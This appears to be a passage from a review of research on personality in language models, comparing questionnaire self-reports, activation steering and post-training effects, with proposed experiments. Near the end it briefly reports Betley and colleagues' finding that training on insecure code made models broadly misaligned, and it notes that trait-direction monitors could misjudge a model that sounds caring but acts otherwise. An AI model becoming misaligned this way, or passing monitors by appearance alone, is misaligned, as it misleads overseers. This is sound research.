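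Song and colleagues also told seven of the models to answer as members of demographic groups, such as people over 80 or people with right-wing views, and measured ten basic values, including power and benevolence, instead of the Big Five. They compared the direction of each shift with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was .60 for a 40-item values questionnaire and −.03 for the response probabilities. As with the agreeable persona, the prompts had the expected effect on the models' self-reports but not on their response probabilities.

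### Controlling for similarity of meaning

Even when questionnaire answers and behaviour do agree, the agreement may come from word meaning. Researchers can estimate how much of it does so from the three tables used to test the systematic distortion hypothesis: correlations between ratings (*R*), correlations between recorded behaviours (*B*) and similarities in meaning (*M*). The partial correlation between ratings and behaviour, with meaning held constant, is

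*r*(*RB*·*M*) = (*r*(*RB*) − *r*(*RM*) × *r*(*BM*)) / √((1 − *r*(*RM*)²)(1 − *r*(*BM*)²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation that ratings and behaviour would have if only meaning linked them. The denominator adjusts for how much of the variation in each table meaning does not explain.

In Shweder and D'Andrade's review of human studies, ratings correlated at .75 with meaning, behaviour at .26 with meaning, and ratings at .25 with behaviour. The partial correlation is therefore

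(.25 − .75 × .26) / √(.4375 × .9324) = .055 / .639 ≈ .09

Most of the match between ratings and behaviour would thus be expected from their separate relations to meaning. This result is approximate because the three figures are averages over several studies. Ordinary significance tests do not work here because each behaviour appears in many pairs. When Geng and colleagues compared trait scales, they handled this problem by shuffling the order of the scales in one table 10,000 times and checking how often the shuffled table matched as well as the original.

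A partial correlation of .09 could result from poor scoring of behaviour, so it does not show that ratings contain almost no information about behaviour. Suppose that crude scoring had shrunk behaviour's correlations with meaning and ratings to a third of their true size. The true correlations would then be .78 and .75, and the partial correlation would be .40.

Romer and Revelle's experiment with eight invented men shows that this can happen. The average correlations imply a partial correlation between the immediate record and the remembered ratings of about .27 for students who chose one trait for each description, and about .85 for those who rated all eight.

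Poor measurement of meaning has the opposite effect. Suppose that ratings and behaviour each correlate at .9 with true similarity of meaning and have nothing else in common, so that they correlate at .81 with each other. If an imperfect measure lowers both .9 correlations to .72, the partial correlation is (.81 − .52)/(1 − .52), or about .6, although it should be zero. A researcher who used crude word vectors as the control could mistake this remaining correlation for a disposition. Vectors from a large language model, such as DeBERTa's, may instead remove too much.

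A low partial correlation between a language model's answers and its behaviour, with meaning held constant, is compatible with strong learned dispositions. If the model's behaviour followed the meanings of trait words perfectly, no variation in behaviour would be left for its answers to explain. The correlation between behaviour and meaning is more informative, provided that researchers score the behaviour without trait words. This correlation should be near zero if the model has only word knowledge and high if it has learned dispositions.

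If the correspondence between behaviour and vocabulary is near zero, the researchers have to check whether the behaviour is stable. Stable behaviour that does not follow the vocabulary would support a structure independent of it, whereas unstable behaviour may only mean that the tasks were bad. A study with 40 behaviours would have 780 pairs to compare, and it would need many models or situations as the rows of its dataset.

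### Steering a model from inside

Researchers can also intervene in the model's internal activity. As a model writes, each of its layers produces activations, a list of several thousand numbers for every piece of a word. Researchers usually find a trait's direction as Geng and colleagues did, by subtracting the model's average activations at one end of the trait from those at the other. They can then add this direction to the activations while the model is working on something else:

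new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Steering changes a model's internal activations along a chosen direction. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used it to test whether a trait's direction affects choices as well as words. They derived a direction for altruism from Qwen 2.5-7B's responses to 50 moral dilemmas, with instructions that encouraged or discouraged altruism. The model then played games involving money at different steering strengths. In one game, it received $100 and decided how much to give another player. The average gift was $15 without steering and reached $55 with it. The score was in dollars, so similarity between trait words cannot directly explain the change.

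With stronger steering towards forgiveness, however, GPT-4.1 mini rated the responses as more forgiving, while the choices in several games became less forgiving. After an earlier betrayal, the steered model wrote about cautiously rebuilding confidence but sent the other player only around $30. Similarly, when the model had to compensate a player it had harmed, steering towards altruism tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half. A study that relied on another model's rating of the text would have greatly overestimated the change in behaviour.

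The altruism result shows that a trait concept inside a model can influence its behaviour, but not that the model is altruistic. The direction came from responses written under instructions to be altruistic, so steering may simply reproduce the effect of those instructions. A model that has learned how generous people behave might act generously only when steered. Without instructions, Qwen's activations resembled those it had when told to be selfish.

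Variation that the researchers did not create would be better evidence of a learned disposition. They could take versions of a model saved at different stages of training, measure how far each version's activations lie along the altruism direction in ordinary use, and check whether this predicts its gifts. As a control, they could steer the model in random directions or towards an unrelated trait. If its gifts rose just as much, altruism would not explain the increase.

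The effect of steering on Big Five traits depends on the test. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They looked for directions in the activations that predicted the characters' scores. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about Extraversion, steering shifted its choices between statements such as *I make friends easily* and *I have little to say*. The effect disappeared when the prompt also described a character.

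Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended answers, although they inspected those answers without scoring them. Directions learned from questionnaire answers thus changed questionnaire answers more clearly than anything else. This fits the word-knowledge explanation, but one of their prompts asked the model to name the primary colours, and steering towards Extraversion should perhaps have little effect on that answer.

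Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, obtained much stronger effects in open-ended answers. For each trait, they used 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They asked 14 models what they would do in situations such as seeing children throw stones at a tied-up dog. In 11 models, steering changed the answers more than a well-established method of personality prompting did. But the answers described hypothetical conduct, and GPT-5.1 judged how much of the trait they expressed. The forgiveness study shows why such judgements may not reflect choices.

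Blas and colleagues also examined how steering one trait affected the other four. In human data, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and low Neuroticism tend to go together, as do Extraversion and Openness. If models had copied these relations, steering one trait should move the others in the same pattern. None of the 13 models in this analysis showed all the expected relations. Agreeableness and Conscientiousness moved together in ten models, but Neuroticism and Conscientiousness moved in opposite directions in only one.

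This could be a sign of independent structure, but there are simpler explanations. The classifiers that scored the answers were trained on the same statements that had produced the steering directions, so overlap between the statements for two traits could make the traits appear to move together. The correlations were also calculated over ten steps of steering strength. They show whether another trait changed steadily, not by how much, so a tiny side effect can produce a correlation close to 1.

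### Whether the directions go beyond the vocabulary

Researchers can probably find a direction for any characteristic that a model can act out, so finding five directions for the Big Five is not evidence that five is the right number. Blas and colleagues also steered models towards sadism and conformity to masculine norms, and *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes directions for a quite different theory of personality. The relations between the directions are more informative, particularly if they differ from the relations between the corresponding words.

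Researchers disagree about how the directions for different traits relate to each other. Frising and Balcells found that their five directions were almost at right angles, which suggests independent traits. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), Pranav Bhandari and colleagues found that some directions were related, such as those for Agreeableness and Openness. Removing the overlap made steering much less effective.

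Right angles are weak evidence of independence, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5-7B, the cosine between them is typically about .02 in size, where 0 means a right angle. Frising and Balcells also averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 totals, so they fitted each direction to at most 41 points in thousands of dimensions. Many directions would fit those points equally well, and the one the calculation selects may not reflect how the model relates one trait to another.

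Geng and colleagues calculated the correlations between their 385 trait directions across the dimensions of the activations. The largest component, with 37 per cent of the variance, ran from *knowledgeable* to *ignorant* and from *precise* to *vague*. The next, with 22 per cent, ran from *warm* to *cold* and from *forgiving* to *vengeful*. Geng and colleagues note that these resemble the intellectual and social dimensions that Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 by asking people how similar trait words are. Because the earlier dimensions also came from judgements about words, the resemblance cannot show whether the components reflect the model's internal structure or the vocabulary.

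The choice of prompts may have inflated the high agreement between the directions and human ratings of fictional characters. To elicit each trait, Geng and colleagues usually told the model to be one of the characters that people had rated highest or lowest on it, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for *cunning*. Such characters also tend to share the other traits that go with it in the human ratings, so the directions may have picked up part of the human pattern from them. For 220 traits that allowed a comparison, the agreement was .775 with characters and .635 without them, and the lower figure is the better estimate.

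*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes 240 trait directions based on instructions to show or suppress each trait. These directions form 28,680 pairs, which would be enough for a detailed comparison with word vectors.

Geng and colleagues excluded near-synonyms as a check, but smaller similarities in meaning remain after such a step. A partial correlation could remove them. Suppose that word vectors matched the human ratings at .70 and the trait directions at .80. An agreement of .77 between the directions and the ratings would then leave

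(.77 − .70 × .80) / √((1 − .70²)(1 − .80²)) ≈ .49

This would show that the directions contain more information than the word vectors. But the human ratings describe fictional characters, so the extra information could be the model's knowledge about people. To study the model's own dispositions, researchers would have to replace the human ratings with a table of how the model's behaviours vary together.

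The directions capture more than the trait words in a text. Geng and colleagues had the model process quoted lines from 256 characters it had not played. The lines contained almost no explicit trait words, but profiles based on the directions still correlated with people's ratings of the same characters, with a median correlation of .33 across all 385 traits.

In one error, Little John appeared cold because his lines are blunt, although people who know the stories consider him a warm companion. Geng and colleagues conclude that the directions capture the personality a character presents in speech, which can differ from the one shown by the character's actions. A monitoring tool based on such directions might wrongly rate a language model as warm if it sounds caring but does not act that way.

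### Changing what a model learns

Comparing models before and after post-training gives some evidence about where their personality structure comes from. Han and colleagues gave questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions, again using repeated runs as rows. Before post-training, self-reported self-control was reliably related only to Conscientiousness and Agreeableness. Afterwards, it was related to all five traits, mostly in the same directions as in people. Post-training therefore made the models' self-descriptions more coherent, but these results do not show whether it also organised their behaviour.

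Song and colleagues' rewritten items help to explain the coherence. In four pairs of models, the value that each item measured accounted for 42 per cent of the variance in answers to the original values questionnaire before post-training and 61 per cent afterwards. With the rewritten items, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. Post-training seems to have strengthened the models' responses to recognisable cues. However, this result comes from only four pairs, and the researchers found no consistent pattern of this kind for the Big Five.

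Post-training also changed the probabilities the models assigned to the ready-made responses to everyday requests. The values that became more or less prominent were similar across the four pairs (average cosine .78), but they did not match the values that changed in the questionnaire (−.10). Different companies' post-training therefore seems to change models' preferred responses in similar ways that the models' self-descriptions do not capture. This is some of the better evidence for structure that does not come from the models' self-descriptions, although the researchers still sorted the responses into human values.

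A more controlled experiment would train one behaviour without naming its trait. Training one behaviour can change others. Jan Betley and colleagues, whose work Frising and Balcells cite, trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models became misaligned much more broadly. But a general shift from good to bad conduct is not evidence for five traits, and trait words also share a broad dimension of favourability.

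To test for a Big Five trait such as Conscientiousness, researchers could train a model to check its arithmetic, using examples that never mention being careful or organized. They could then count how often it follows formatting instructions, finishes every part of a long task and corrects its own errors. If Conscientiousness is a learned disposition, these behaviours should improve together, and more than behaviours related to other traits. If only the arithmetic changes, the model may have learned how the word *conscientious* is used without having the disposition.

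A third possibility is that the model starts writing longer answers to every question, because checking adds text. That would point to a verbosity dimension that overlaps with several human traits. A comparison model should receive the same amount of training on an unrelated behaviour, since any additional training can have side effects.

Researchers could also alter the vocabulary before training, for example by removing every sentence that contains a trait adjective. The model could still learn from stories that people who share food also comfort their friends. If these behaviours went together in the model's own conduct, trait adjectives could not be the cause. This filtering would also remove a lot of text about people, so researchers should remove an equal amount of similar text without trait adjectives from the comparison model's training data.

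Another method keeps the sentences but replaces each occurrence of a trait adjective with a different one at random. This removes the information about which traits go together. If the word-knowledge explanation is right, the five factors should disappear from the model's questionnaire answers while its behaviour stays much the same. If its behaviour also became less organised, the trait words would have helped to shape it.

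The replacement must be random each time. If researchers exchanged *organized* and *talkative* everywhere, each word would take on the other's meaning, and the factors would stay the same with the two words swapped. A consistent exchange would be useful if it were made only in texts about psychology. A model that then grouped *organized* with *outgoing* would be relying more on textbook knowledge than on ordinary usage. All these experiments require training models from scratch, which limits them to fairly small models that may be unable to answer a questionnaire coherently without post-training.

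Comparing languages is a natural version of the same experiment, since even narrow word lists produced six factors instead of five in Hungarian and Italian. Researchers could give one multilingual model trait words collected separately in two languages and have it play the same money games in both. If the model's answers reflect only word knowledge, their factors should change with the language of the questions, while its choices in the games need not change. If the model learned its dispositions mainly from English text, the same behaviours should correlate in both languages.

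None of the studies discussed above trained a model on a single Big Five behaviour in this way, altered the trait vocabulary or made this comparison between languages. The language test needs the fewest resources because it can use existing models. But it would need precise measurements, because two languages could be distinguished only by the smaller, less stable factors.
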